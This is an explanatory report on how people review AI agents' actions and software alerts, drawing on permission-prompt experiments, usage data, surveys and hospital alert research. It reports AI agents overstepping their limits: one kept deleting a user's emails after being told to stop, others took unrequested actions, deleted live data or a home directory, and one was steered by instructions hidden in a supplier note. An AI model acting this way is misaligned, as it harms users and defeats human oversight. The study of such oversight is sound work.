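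Errors should be easier to catch under opt-in review because they are less rare among the decisions reviewed. In the earlier refund example, the 500 decisions that customers asked about had an error rate of 5%, compared with 1% overall. But this advantage is probably too small on its own. In Wolfe's experiment, people found 70% of the tools when one in a hundred images contained one and 93% when half did, an improvement of about a third. In the refund example, opt-in review needs a catch rate four times as high to catch as many errors as default review. If rarity affects the detection of refund errors and hidden tools similarly, most of that difference would have to come from something else, such as customers telling the clerk what went wrong.

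## Experiments on approving the actions of AI agents

As well as suggesting answers, AI agents run commands, delete files, send messages and spend money on a user's behalf. Many ask for permission first, so the user has to judge an action before it happens, often while trying to do other work.

### How a permission prompt works

The language model inside an agent can only write requests, such as a command to delete a folder, which the software around it carries out. The software can first pause and show the request to the user, who can typically allow it once, allow all similar requests from then on, or refuse. The request isn't carried out until the user answers, as in the pilots' management by consent. If an agent asks about every action unless the user changes the settings, the review is opt-out.

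Telling an agent to ask for approval does not guarantee that it will. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who instructed her agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her inbox anyway, and continued after she told it to stop.

Users often get little information to judge a request by. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most approval prompts in real products show a raw command on a single line. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but runs whatever code the file contains. Refusing can also take more work than approving, because the user may have to explain what the agent should do instead.

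### One dangerous command among ordinary ones

The 13.6% catch rate mentioned earlier comes from an experiment in which Anthropic inserted one dangerous command into each tester's Claude Code session. A research vendor had recruited the testers for what they understood to be a coding study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not that the study was about approvals. Approving the command did no harm, because only the text of the prompt had changed.

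Anthropic also gave the same commands to the automated classifier that replaces the user's approval in auto mode. It blocked 937 of them, or 89%. The published figures are enough to work out how far the two overlapped:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Together, the testers and the classifier would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the classifier alone. Testers refused about 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked, but only 5% of those it allowed. The commands the classifier missed therefore seem to have been harder for people to catch too. An organisation that has people review whatever an automated check lets through should not expect them to catch errors at their usual rate.

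Testers refused the dangerous command about 17% of the time when it appeared early in a session, and about 5% of the time after 50 or more prompts. This drop is consistent with effort decay, but five in six testers approved the command even early on, so effects that built up during the session can't explain most of the misses.

Careless testers may also be overrepresented among those who reached 50 prompts, because testers who click through prompts without reading them get through more in the same time. Anthropic does not say whether it chose the position of the dangerous command at random.

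Besides having little to lose, the testers may not all have been good at reading commands. Anthropic calls them "professional testers" in its text but "paid developers" in the caption of its chart, which the programmer Simon Willison quotes on his blog. Still, people have done badly in more realistic settings. In *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026), 303 people did everyday and professional tasks with agents that had been turned against them, and only 8.6% noticed.

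Anthropic published its figures in the announcement that made auto mode the default, so it had an interest in human review looking weak. It gave no false-alarm rate for the testers or the classifier, which makes both catch rates harder to judge. The test commands may also have favored the classifier if the company had the same dangers in mind when it wrote the test and built the safeguard. Willison accepts that auto mode is better than constant approval requests. But he wants independent confirmation that it stops attackers who hide instructions in material the agent reads, and he doubts it could catch a harmless-looking command that fetches a malicious package.

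The experiment's biggest gap for choosing a review default is that no group received fewer prompts. The experiment compares people with a classifier, not opt-out review with opt-in review. A command that the classifier blocks can also still run, because Claude may ask the user to approve it and the user may agree.

### An assistant that goes beyond its task

Yan's experiment shows what can happen when an automated filter returns decisions to people. In it, 113 participants in the United States, none of whom worked in the software industry, each supervised a simulated personal assistant through one day of email, travel and errands. Of the assistant's 18 actions, 11 were necessary for its tasks and seven went beyond them. The seven included reading the user's bank transactions, permanently deleting an old timesheet and buying a $25 airport lounge pass. The prompts described each action in plain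 language.

One group approved or refused every action. A second group reviewed only the actions selected by an AI model, which had judged each action against the task in advance. The model let eight actions go ahead and sent ten to the participant, including all seven overreaching ones. The third group chose whether the assistant should go ahead, ask first or never act in each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and accessing private information. Five necessary actions, such as searching the inbox, fell outside these categories and ran automatically.

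| | Approved every action | Had a filter | Wrote their own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Prompts per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Overreaching actions that reached the person | 100% | 100% | 81% |
| Share of these that the person approved | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Overreaching actions blocked in total | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |

The first two groups nearly provide the comparison missing from Anthropic's study. Both saw all seven overreaching actions, but the filter group saw them among ten prompts instead of 18. The filter group's instructions also said that the assistant would ask about actions it was unsure of, which hinted that each prompt deserved some thought. This group spent about 12 seconds on each prompt, compared with about eight in the group that reviewed every action, but it blocked slightly fewer overreaching actions.

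A gap of six percentage points could easily be due to chance in groups this small, but the results show no sign of the improvement expected from a shorter queue. Eighteen prompts may be too few for effort decay to set in, so someone who faces hundreds a day might benefit more from a filter.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report a similar result in *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, a study in which 48 people supervised agents on live websites. Which of four supervision methods people used had a more reliable effect on how often they encountered problematic actions than on whether they corrected the ones they could see. In the terms used for review defaults, it is easier to change which faults reach a person than to change the catch rate.

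### Why people approved what they had asked to see

In Yan's experiment, the participants who wrote rules chose "ask", which meant reviewing the action themselves, for 114 of their 140 rules. They chose "never" for 16 and "go ahead" for ten. The screen preselected nothing, so they had to choose. Even for private information, 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask", although "never" would have blocked two overreaching actions without blocking any necessary ones. They could not have known this when they wrote the rules.

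They then approved 133 of the 199 overreaching actions they were asked about. Their approval rate was the highest of the three groups for all seven actions. For instance, 17 of the 23 people who were asked whether the assistant could read their private messages allowed it (74%), compared with 35% of the group asked to approve every action.

This suggests that people won't always scrutinise what they have asked to review. But the rule-writers had asked in advance to see whole categories of action, whereas refund customers usually request a check because they suspect a particular error.

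Yan assigned the first participants at random but later recruited people only for the rules group, to bring its numbers closer to the others. This might explain some of the difference, but the gap existed before the change. Among the 94 usable participants recruited by then, rule-writers blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than people asked to approve each action, with an uncertainty range of 10 to 40 points.

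However, only 16 of those 94 had written rules, compared with 34 and 44 in the other groups. If the three arrangements were equally likely, a split this uneven would arise by chance less than once in 500 tries. More people may have given up on the rules version before finishing, and those who stayed may have been unusually easygoing.

The rule-writers' approval rate is also inflated because the strictest of them chose "never" and so got no prompts to refuse. This cannot explain the whole gap, since the 39.6% blocked in total includes everything the "never" rules stopped. Tiredness is also an unlikely explanation, because rule-writers saw fewer prompts than the people who approved every action and spent slightly longer on each.

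Some approvals may not have been mistakes. Yan counted an action as overreach if it went beyond the task, whether or not the user would mind, and at least 84% of each group approved a call to the airport to confirm the flight. But rule-writers also approved 24 of 56 overreaching actions of a kind they had ruled out before the task began.

People who wrote rules might have felt that they had already dealt with the risk, so that an assistant that stopped to ask seemed to be behaving properly. This is a guess, because Yan did not ask for reasons. Participants reported feeling in control under all three arrangements, so asking them whether their oversight was working would not have shown which group blocked the least.

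### How much a prompt tells the user

People may also approve a dangerous action because the prompt contains too little information. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 80 volunteers in four groups of 20. Each person judged 12 actions, half of which broke the user's instructions.

In one scenario, a user tells an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. Instructions hidden in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice data into a file, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name is ordinary, so the user can recognise the problem only by knowing how the agent made the file.

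| What the prompt showed | Unsafe actions approved | Safe actions approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| The details, the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged to show the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

The catch rate rose from 45% with the short description to about 76% with the consequence display. Most of the gain came from adding information. It is unclear whether rearranging the information also helped, because the adjusted estimate ranges from 20 percentage points fewer unsafe approvals to 4 points more.

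The better prompts also took about twice as long to answer. At 100 prompts a day, an extra 17 seconds on each would add almost half an hour, and a busy programmer might stop reading them. Hossain's volunteers had only 12 requests to judge and no other work to do. Half of the requests were unsafe, so the volunteers also had more reason to expect trouble. These differences may explain why even the volunteers who saw the short description caught three times as large a share of unsafe actions as Anthropic's testers did.

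Better information might therefore raise the catch rate under either review default, but it would add less reading under opt-in review, where people see fewer prompts.

### What repetition does to security warnings

There is little direct evidence on how approving agents' actions wears people down. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models this fatigue with simulated reviewers and proposes studying real ones next. Researchers have studied computer security warnings for much longer. They call it habituation when people respond less to something after seeing it repeatedly, and this could be one reason reviewers put in less effort over time.

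*Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) followed 102 students for three weeks. Every weekday, the students installed and ranked apps on their own phones. Some apps requested permissions that the researchers had told students never to accept, such as deleting their photos, and every student had passed a quiz on these permissions. Students who always saw the same style of warning rejected 87% of the risky apps at the start but only 55% at the end. When the warning's appearance kept changing, the figure fell only to 76%.

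The students saw fewer than five warnings a day on average, and more than a third were about risky apps, so the decline did not depend on a heavy workload or on risks being rare. Some students may have grown bolder because nothing bad had happened. But changing the design helped, even though a new colour or animation is no evidence of danger, which suggests that people were also paying less attention to the unchanging warnings. In a related experiment with brain scans and eye tracking, attention to warnings fell over a working week and partly recovered between days.

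Random assignment in *The Fog of Warnings* (Vance, Eargle and colleagues, 2019) makes the link to repetition clearer. In the online experiment, 600 people sorted pictures of Batman into drawings and photographs. Each person saw one security message, either after the first picture or after 14 routine notices about their performance. When the message looked like the notices and asked for access to the person's location, about 25% accepted it after the first picture and about 46% after the 14 notices. Acceptance did not reliably increase for messages that looked very different from the notices.

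To test whether people were just getting tired, the researchers showed some participants a picture of a yellow duck instead of a warning. These participants dismissed the duck no faster after 14 notices than at the start, so tiredness probably was not the cause. The results support Anthropic's interpretation of its long sessions, because they show that a few harmless messages can weaken people's response to a risky one. The effect could be strong with a coding agent, where a dangerous command appears in the same kind of box as safe ones.

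These experiments also give a rough idea of how much an organisation could gain by asking people less often. As in the refund example, a short queue can break even by having a higher catch rate. The share of faults it must include is the long queue's catch rate divided by its own. Suppose that repetition caused the whole decline in each experiment, and that a short queue would keep people as alert as they were at the start:

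| | Catch rate early on | Catch rate after repetition | Share of faults the short queue must include |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's testers | 17% | 5% | 29% |
| Students with unchanging app warnings | 87% | 55% | 63% |
| Batman task, location request | 75% | 54% | 72% |

These break-even points are optimistic for opt-in review, because people get used to even a short queue after a few weeks. They also vary widely. An agent that asked about half of its dangerous actions would do better than one that asked about everything if its users behaved like Anthropic's testers, but worse if they behaved like the students. Even at the break-even point for Anthropic's testers, people would catch only 5% of the dangerous commands.

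Changing the prompts may work better than only reducing their number. *Harder to Ignore?* (Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues, 2014) found that heavy repetition cut the share of people who responded to a change in a pop-up message to about a third, but there was no such drop when people had to interact with the changed text. A follow-up, also called *The Fog of Warnings* (2025), likewise showed in two field experiments and a brain-imaging study that giving warnings a distinct look or a different way of responding makes people less likely to treat them like routine notifications.

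A coding agent could apply this by making the user type the name of a folder before deleting it. Doing this for every command would be slow, so the agent would need a way to identify the risky ones. If it missed a dangerous command, users would see an ordinary prompt, and those who had learned to expect a special prompt for anything dangerous might trust the command more as a result.

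## Usage records and surveys from coding agents

Experiments on approving agents' actions usually cover a single session, but the companies that make coding agents can see what users do over months of real work. Researchers have also surveyed developers about their habits. These records and surveys show how often people keep, change or work around a review default. They are much weaker evidence of how often people catch errors, because nobody knows which of the millions of approved actions were faulty.

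### From asking first to automatic checking

Users who tired of Claude Code's original approval prompts could switch them all off or confine the agent to a sandbox, a closed-off part of the computer. Setting up a sandbox takes work. In March 2026, Anthropic added auto mode as a middle option. In auto mode, the agent can read files and edit its current project without a check. An AI classifier compares riskier actions, such as most shell commands, with what the user asked for. If the classifier blocks an action, the agent tries another approach or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking about each action.

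On August 14, auto mode became the default for new sessions on most individual and team plans. Users who had set a different default kept it, though some saw a one-time offer to switch. On October 22, Anthropic announced that most of its other Claude apps would follow a week later on the same plans. It said the switch for enterprise customers was still to come.

The change moved Claude Code from opt-out review to nearly opt-in review. Users still see some actions, but mainly those that the classifier blocks or the agent flags.

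Other coding agents never shared a single default. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* compares the settings of six tools, including Claude Code's original one:

| | Changing project files | Using files outside the project | Sandbox for shell commands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code (original) | asks | asks | optional |
| Codex | allows | asks to read, refuses to write | on |
| OpenCode | allows | asks | none |
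| Gemini CLI | asks | refuses | optional |
| Cursor | allows | allows | on |
| Copilot in VS Code | asks | refuses | optional |

The file settings apply only to each tool's built-in functions for handling files. Shell commands follow separate rules, so an agent that can't open a file with the built-in functions can sometimes open it with a shell command. Codex and Cursor also offer to rerun a command outside the sandbox if it fails inside. Because defaults differ this much between tools, an approval rate from one tool is a poor guide to how carefully people use another.

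### How users got round the prompts

When Anthropic introduced auto mode in March, it reported that users accepted 93% of permission prompts. By August they accepted 97%, so the share they refused had more than halved. Users may have become less careful, but the agents may also have improved, or the mix of users and prompts may have changed.

Many users had stopped seeing some or all of the prompts. According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed, and about half of active command-line users had written standing permissions for shell commands. Anthropic says that 5% allowed any command and another 43% had rules with nearly the same effect, such as allowing anything written in Python. It is unclear whether these percentages are of all users or only of those who wrote rules, so the share of users who had given the agent almost unlimited permission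 to run commands could be about half or about a quarter.

Users therefore did not review every action under an ask-first default. If dangerous actions were spread evenly across sessions, at least a quarter would have run without being shown to anyone. If users in the other sessions caught them as rarely as Anthropic's 1,053 testers did, they would have stopped about 10% of all dangerous actions, and fewer after accounting for standing permissions. The actual share could be higher, since some people bypass the checks only where the agent can do little damage.

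Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, warn against treating repeated approval as a lasting preference, because it may reflect fatigue or a deadline. When a prompt offers a "don't ask again" button, a tired user who clicks it turns one careless approval into a permanent rule. Effort decay can therefore lower the review rate as well as the catch rate.

### Approving a plan or approving each step

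Claude Code users reject plans about 13 times as often as individual requests. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* presents Plan Mode as an answer to approval fatigue. The agent proposes a plan, and the user can edit or approve the whole plan before work starts. Anthropic finds that users mostly want to judge the general strategy.

Developers' own accounts support this. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 people who use coding agents. Respondents most often stepped in because the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading the wrong way (65%), or had chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%). Only 34% mentioned a risky or destructive command. A user could spot many of the misunderstandings and poor approaches by reading the agent's plan.

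Reviewing an agent's plan helps less when the agent has the right goal but makes a mistake in carrying it out. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* analyses 290 public reports of agents that damaged or leaked files, or had flaws that would let them do so. In 76 reports, the agent pursued the wrong goal, for example by deleting files it should have archived. In 27, it understood the task but used a tool incorrectly. A plan to delete a file named "~" would have looked harmless, but one agent that tried this erased the user's home directory, because "~" is also shorthand for that directory.

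Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which developers treated an agent's plan as a faithful guide to what it would do. People probably check a plan more carefully than individual steps before approving it, but that check doesn't cover everything the agent does afterwards. Airline pilots in the simulator studies likewise found errors in execution harder to notice than wrong instructions.

### More auto-approval and more interruptions

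Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) describes how people used Claude Code while it still asked for approval by default. Users with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval about 20% of the time, compared with more than 40% for those who had reached 750 sessions. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with about ten sessions. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted, and typically takes about 45 seconds.

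Anthropic interprets this as a change in how users oversee the agent. New users approve each action beforehand, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users watch the agent and step in when something goes wrong. If so, experienced users direct their attention better, and counting approvals would miss most of their oversight.

The same figures could also reflect neglect. A new user who dislikes an action can refuse the prompt. With auto-approval on, interrupting is the only way to stop the agent, so interruptions could rise even if people were paying less attention overall. Anthropic adds that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more correction. The data could cover only five months, so anyone who reached 750 sessions averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have been more willing to trust the agent from the start.

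There is little sign that people interrupted the agent to guard against danger. Their most common reason, as told to the agent or inferred by Claude from the session, was to supply missing context or a correction (32%), followed by the agent being slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Stopping a dangerous action was not among the five most common reasons, though some corrections may have prevented harm.

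The survey by Wu and colleagues also gives some reason to doubt that people compensate for giving agents more freedom. Developers who granted more autonomy did not report using more safeguards. In 48 of 77 comparisons, each pairing a type of work with a type of action, they were more likely to approve the action without close review. They may have relied on watching the agent instead, as 57% of all respondents said they did.

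Watching an agent work can be effective when the user can undo its mistakes. In Anthropic's sample of actions taken by the agents of business customers and other developers, only 0.8% appeared irreversible. The user may be too late to interrupt those, because an agent can delete a database or send a password before the user can read the command.

### Serious harm in flagged sessions

The only published comparison of harm in real Claude Code sessions found serious harm less often in auto mode than with manual approval. In May and June 2026, Anthropic examined sessions that its safety systems had flagged, using data from people who had agreed to share it. An AI model graded how harmful the agent's actions were and how explicitly the user had asked for them. The agent did serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, in 6.3% of the manually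 approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions.

This was before the default changed, so users had chosen their own mode. Anthropic recommended manual review for high-stakes systems, so the manual sessions may have had more opportunities for serious harm, however carefully people reviewed them.

The percentages also depend on how many sessions the safety systems flagged. If they flagged 1,000 of 100,000 manual sessions and 3,000 of 100,000 auto mode sessions, there would be 63 seriously harmful sessions in manual mode and 72 in auto mode, even though auto mode has the lower percentage. Anthropic does not give the number flagged in each mode. Anthropic's result fits the tester experiment, but it can't show how much harm the new default will prevent.

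### What developers say about their own reviewing

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) points out that research on human oversight has focused on theory and artificial checking tasks. In surveys, people at least describe their ordinary work.

Wu and colleagues asked developers how they reviewed both the code an agent wrote and the actions it took while writing it. Of the 105 who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one of seven types of action without close review. Among the others it was 67%, a difference that could easily be due to chance, so how carefully developers reviewed code did little to predict how carefully they reviewed actions before approving them.

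Developers who inspected diffs, which show exactly which lines have changed, approved requests more carefully and were less likely to allow destructive commands or access to sensitive files. A diff gives them something concrete to check, whereas answering a permission prompt requires them to predict what the action will do. But these developers may simply have been more careful people.

Knowing about the risks did not seem to make developers review agents' actions more closely. Among developers who had heard of security or privacy problems with agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of the rest. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. This is a reason to doubt that warnings alone would lead people to check more carefully, though it doesn't show that warnings cause carelessness.

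Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered questions about permission requests:

| How people said they handled requests | Share |
|---|---|
| Read them carefully | 47.7% |
| Skim them | 33.6% |
| Approve by default | 20.6% |
| Have become less careful over time | 33.6% |
| Check requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more carefully | 76.6% |

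The last row is the best evidence here that people focus their attention where it matters. They could do this and still approve 97% of requests if most requests are harmless. But people may describe themselves as more careful than they are, and both surveys relied on volunteers. Approving a familiar, low-risk action without close review can be sensible, so Wu and colleagues treat it as a habit and not necessarily a mistake.

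*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* counts failed user review as a factor in 105 of the 290 reports of file damage. In 80 of those 105, the user had let actions run without prompts, and in 31, the prompt did not show what the action would do (some reports involved both). Where the outcome was known, 40% of the harm was permanent.

These counts can't show how much riskier it is to skip the prompts. People post about a wiped drive but seldom about a bad command they refused, and nobody counted the sessions that went well. The agent or the software around it also contributed to most of the reported incidents, so users were rarely the only cause.

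### When the queue doubles

Developers also review finished code before it is added to a shared project. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) followed a software company whose technology chief set a goal of doubling output with AI within a year. Their data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests (proposed changes to the code). The average number of pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026.

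The total number of pull requests roughly tripled, partly because the company had more active developers, while the number of human reviewers grew only 1.5-fold. The share of pull requests that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. The share with automated review rose from about 19% to 84%.

People commented on a smaller share of pull requests by the end, but on a larger number of them. For every 100 pull requests at the start, there were about 310 at the end. People commented on about 39 of the first 100 and 65 of the later 310, an increase roughly in line with the growth in the number of reviewers. The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, but silently approved about twice as many as before. The extra work seems to have led each person to approve more pull requests without writing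 more detailed reviews, as the theory of busy queues would predict. Comments are only a rough measure of scrutiny, though, because a reviewer can read a pull request carefully and approve it without commenting.

The share of changes that developers later reverted (undid) stayed flat, which is some reassurance that the loss of human review did no obvious damage. But the total number of changes tripled, so developers reverted about three times as many. They also revert a faulty change only if somebody notices the fault and chooses to undo it, and fewer human reviewers might notice fewer faults. He et al. also found no increase in fixes after changes were accepted, but hidden security flaws or code that is hard to maintain could take longer to surface.

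The company had an output target and changed how it reviewed code at about the same time, so the study does not isolate the effect of a review default. But it shows that a rule or habit of reviewing everything can weaken without anyone formally ending it.

Automated review may not relieve the people who still review code. In a survey for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), developers said that AI review improved quality and speed, though some worried about relying on it too much. Those who used it did not report less difficulty keeping up with the volume of reviews, but they may have adopted it because they were already struggling.

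### Supporting reviewers or replacing them

Mitchell and colleagues agree with Anthropic that people stop paying attention to repeated prompts. Anthropic's main response is to have a classifier check most actions, while Mitchell and colleagues want developers and employers to make human oversight work better.

Some researchers argue that overseeing agents weakens the skills needed to oversee them. People who mostly approve an agent's work get less practice doing it themselves, so they become worse at judging it. If companies then train agents on what users approve, the agents may learn to produce confident summaries that a tired person will accept. These researchers also argue that better explanations would not be enough, because people would still need the attention and knowledge to use them.

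The remedies Mitchell and colleagues propose include showing reviewers a complete piece of work at once instead of interrupting them at every step. Employers could also plant errors and give reviewers a break or a different task when they miss one. They could drop output targets and have someone who doesn't benefit from an approval give it. These ideas draw on research in other fields, and Mitchell and colleagues do not test them as a package on people using coding agents.

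The case for automated checking has more direct evidence. In Anthropic's tests, the classifier's performance stayed the same however long a session lasted. Anthropic argues that laws requiring a person to approve every action would add friction without necessarily making agents safer. It has a commercial interest in this conclusion, since it reports that business users of auto mode produce about 25% more pull requests.

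But a classifier that beats someone clicking through prompts may not beat a careful reviewer. When Anthropic launched auto mode, it conceded that anyone who already checked every action carefully might be worse off using it. The classifier had missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as approved by the user.

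Only the user can say for certain whether an agent has made that kind of mistake. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* makes this its main argument for keeping people involved, because a request such as "fix this bug" leaves out much of what the user would or wouldn't accept. But asking the user doesn't fully solve the problem. Participants in Yan's experiment approved almost half of the overreaching actions that a filter sent them.

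Another option is to let the user decide after seeing the result. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* describes a file system that keeps an agent's changes separate until the user accepts them. In eight of 11 tests with hidden damage, agents noticed and undid the damage themselves, and in the other three the user could still reject the changes. On 112 routine tasks, the system needed fewer interactions with the user, and agents succeeded as often as before. The user still has to examine the changes at the end, and the system must still get the user's permission before an agent opens a secret file, because nobody can undo a leak.

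## Hospital records: alerts, drafted messages and shared reading of scans

For decades, hospitals have recorded how people respond to a computer's advice, probably for longer than any other workplace. The advice comes from clinical decision support, software that compares a patient's details with stored medical knowledge and recommends what to do. *Do computerised clinical decision support systems for prescribing change practice?*, a review of research from 1990 to 2007, lists uses such as choosing a drug, checking for allergies and adjusting a dose. A doctor who orders penicillin for a patient with a recorded allergy to it may see a warning and have to cancel the order or override the warning.

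With a hospital alert, software checks a doctor's decision, whereas in the refund queue a person checks the software's. A default that shows alerts automatically therefore controls when doctors get advice from software, not when they review its work. The hospital records are still useful because in both cases busy people are asked to stop and think about a long series of messages, many of which turn out not to matter.

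### Advice that appears and advice people have to seek

Kawamoto, Houlihan and Balas (2005), in *Improving clinical practice using clinical decision support systems*, reviewed 70 randomised trials with about 6,000 clinicians and 130,000 patients. Decision support significantly improved care in 68% of the trials. It succeeded 75% of the time when clinicians got the advice automatically, and never when they had to look for it. Kawamoto and colleagues conclude that advice must take little effort to receive and act on.

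This is a comparison between different trials, so the automatic systems may have been better in other ways too. Roshanov, Fernandes and colleagues later analysed 162 trials in *Features of effective computerised clinical decision support systems* (2013) and found that automatic advice did not predict success. Advice built into electronic records or ordering software did better than stand-alone advice in the trials up to 2003 that Kawamoto and colleagues reviewed, but worse in the larger set. Roshanov and colleagues suggest that a prompt loses its influence when it appears alongside many others. If so, a default that works well on its own may stop working once every department has added its own prompt.

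Clinicians also ignore a lot of the advice available to them. *Do providers use computerized clinical decision support systems?* (Kouri, Yamada and colleagues, 2022) pooled 55 studies of tools that clinicians were free to leave unopened or dismiss. Clinicians used the tools in about 34% of possible cases, with an uncertainty range of 23% to 47%. Another 388 studies would have qualified but did not report use. If a tool in one of those studies failed to improve care, readers can't tell whether the advice was poor or clinicians never looked at it.

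### Asking for a reason

Both reviews found that systems that make doctors give a reason before overriding an alert succeeded more often. Roshanov and colleagues estimate that the requirement multiplied the odds of success by 11, though the true figure could be anywhere from 2 to 64.

Requiring a reason for overriding an alert makes disagreeing with it more work, which helps patients when the alert is right and can hurt them when it is wrong. Roshanov and colleagues describe a trial of an alert about combining the blood thinner warfarin with a certain antibiotic. To go ahead, prescribers had to certify that the patient had a particular kind of pneumonia or contact a pharmacist. They dropped the order 57% of the time, compared with 13% for a control group of prescribers who got a phone call from a pharmacist instead. But the researchers ended the trial because four patients were inappropriately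 delayed in getting one of the two drugs.

### What a high override rate means

Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, followed 112 doctors and nurse practitioners at clinics in and around New York from 2010 to 2013. The typical clinician accepted 19% of reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations. Clinicians accepted less than 1% of warnings about drug interactions and allergies. Earlier research cited in the paper found override rates between 49% and 96%.

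More recent override rates vary widely by alert. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (2026) notes that override rates can still exceed 90%. But in *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice*, clinicians overrode only 37% of 2,361 warnings that a patient's genes could affect how their body handles certain painkillers.

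Overriding an alert, like approving a coding agent's request, is usually the quickest way to carry on working. A high rate of either suggests carelessness only if people should have stopped more often. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* describes a large academic hospital where clinicians received an average of 48 alerts per admission, 92% of which were judged clinically insignificant on later review. A doctor who responded perfectly would have acted on about four of the 48 and overridden the rest.

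Some alerts appear when they shouldn't. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* includes one that prompts doctors to verify a patient's list of home medicines but can appear before the pharmacist has finished working on it.

An override can also mean that the clinician is postponing a decision. In *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert*, clinicians overrode 742 of 1,243 alerts about high blood pressure in patients with kidney disease. In 650 of those overrides, they said they would repeat the measurement, review the chart or talk to the patient. These are sensible steps before changing a prescription, but they are also convenient options to click, and a click does not show that the clinician followed through.

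The overrides of painkiller warnings give some evidence that clinicians were thinking about the patient. They overrode 60% of warnings when the patient had taken this type of painkiller before, but only about 4% otherwise. They also overrode fewer warnings for patients whose genes slowed the drug's breakdown most (30%, compared with 39% for the rest). Earlier use is a reason to override that a doctor might know about and the software might not take into account, though it does not prove that the drug is safe for that patient.

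Someone has to review the charts to find out whether overrides are right. Ancker and colleagues cite a small study in which experts looked for inappropriate overrides of warfarin warnings. The only factor associated with these mistakes was the number of unimportant alerts that arrived at the same time. This finding is more relevant to the catch rate than any override rate, because it concerns warnings that clinicians should have acted on. It also suggests that showing everything can make the few important items harder to notice.

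### More alerts and repeated alerts

Ancker and colleagues tested two explanations of alert fatigue, the tendency to respond less to alerts when there are many of them. People may be overloaded, with too many messages to pick out the useful ones, or they may become desensitised to an alert after seeing it many times.

The evidence supported the overload explanation more. For each additional reminder a clinician received per visit, the chance of accepting any one of them was 30% lower. About a quarter of reminders were repeats for the same patient in the same year, and acceptance was also 10% lower for every five percentage points added to that share. Clinicians who had overridden a reminder once overrode its repeats 88% of the time. But clinicians who saw more patients did not accept fewer alerts, so being busy in general does not seem to be the cause.

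If the number of reminders caused the 30% drop, adding reminders would eventually reduce the total that clinicians accept. Going from two per visit to three would still raise the total by 5% (3 × 0.7 ÷ 2 = 1.05), but going from three to four would lower it by 7% (4 × 0.7 ÷ 3 = 0.93). The typical clinician in the study already received 3.2. However, Ancker and colleagues only observed differences between clinicians, and those who received more reminders may have had patients for whom the reminders were less useful.

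They found little sign of desensitisation. Acceptance peaked early and then fell for only one of six newly introduced reminders. That reminder was for flu vaccination, and patients who came late in the season had probably been vaccinated elsewhere. Acceptance of the painkiller warnings also held steady, at 60% in both 2020 and 2024. In the experiments on security warnings, by contrast, people's responses weakened within weeks. But Ancker and colleagues cite a trial in which doctors' response to alerts about recruiting patients for research fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

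One possible reason for the difference is that the New York clinicians typically received over 4,000 reminders a year. They may have given a new reminder in a familiar box as little attention from the start as they gave the old ones. Effort decay would then be hard to see in the record of any single alert, because it had happened before the alert arrived.

### Fewer alerts and quieter ones

Hospitals have tried to regain staff's attention by removing alerts. Ancker and colleagues cite a children's hospital where pharmacists' override rate fell from 93% to 86% after the hospital removed irrelevant warnings. At the academic hospital with 48 alerts per admission, a redesign cut alerts by 75%, and clinicians accepted more of the remainder.

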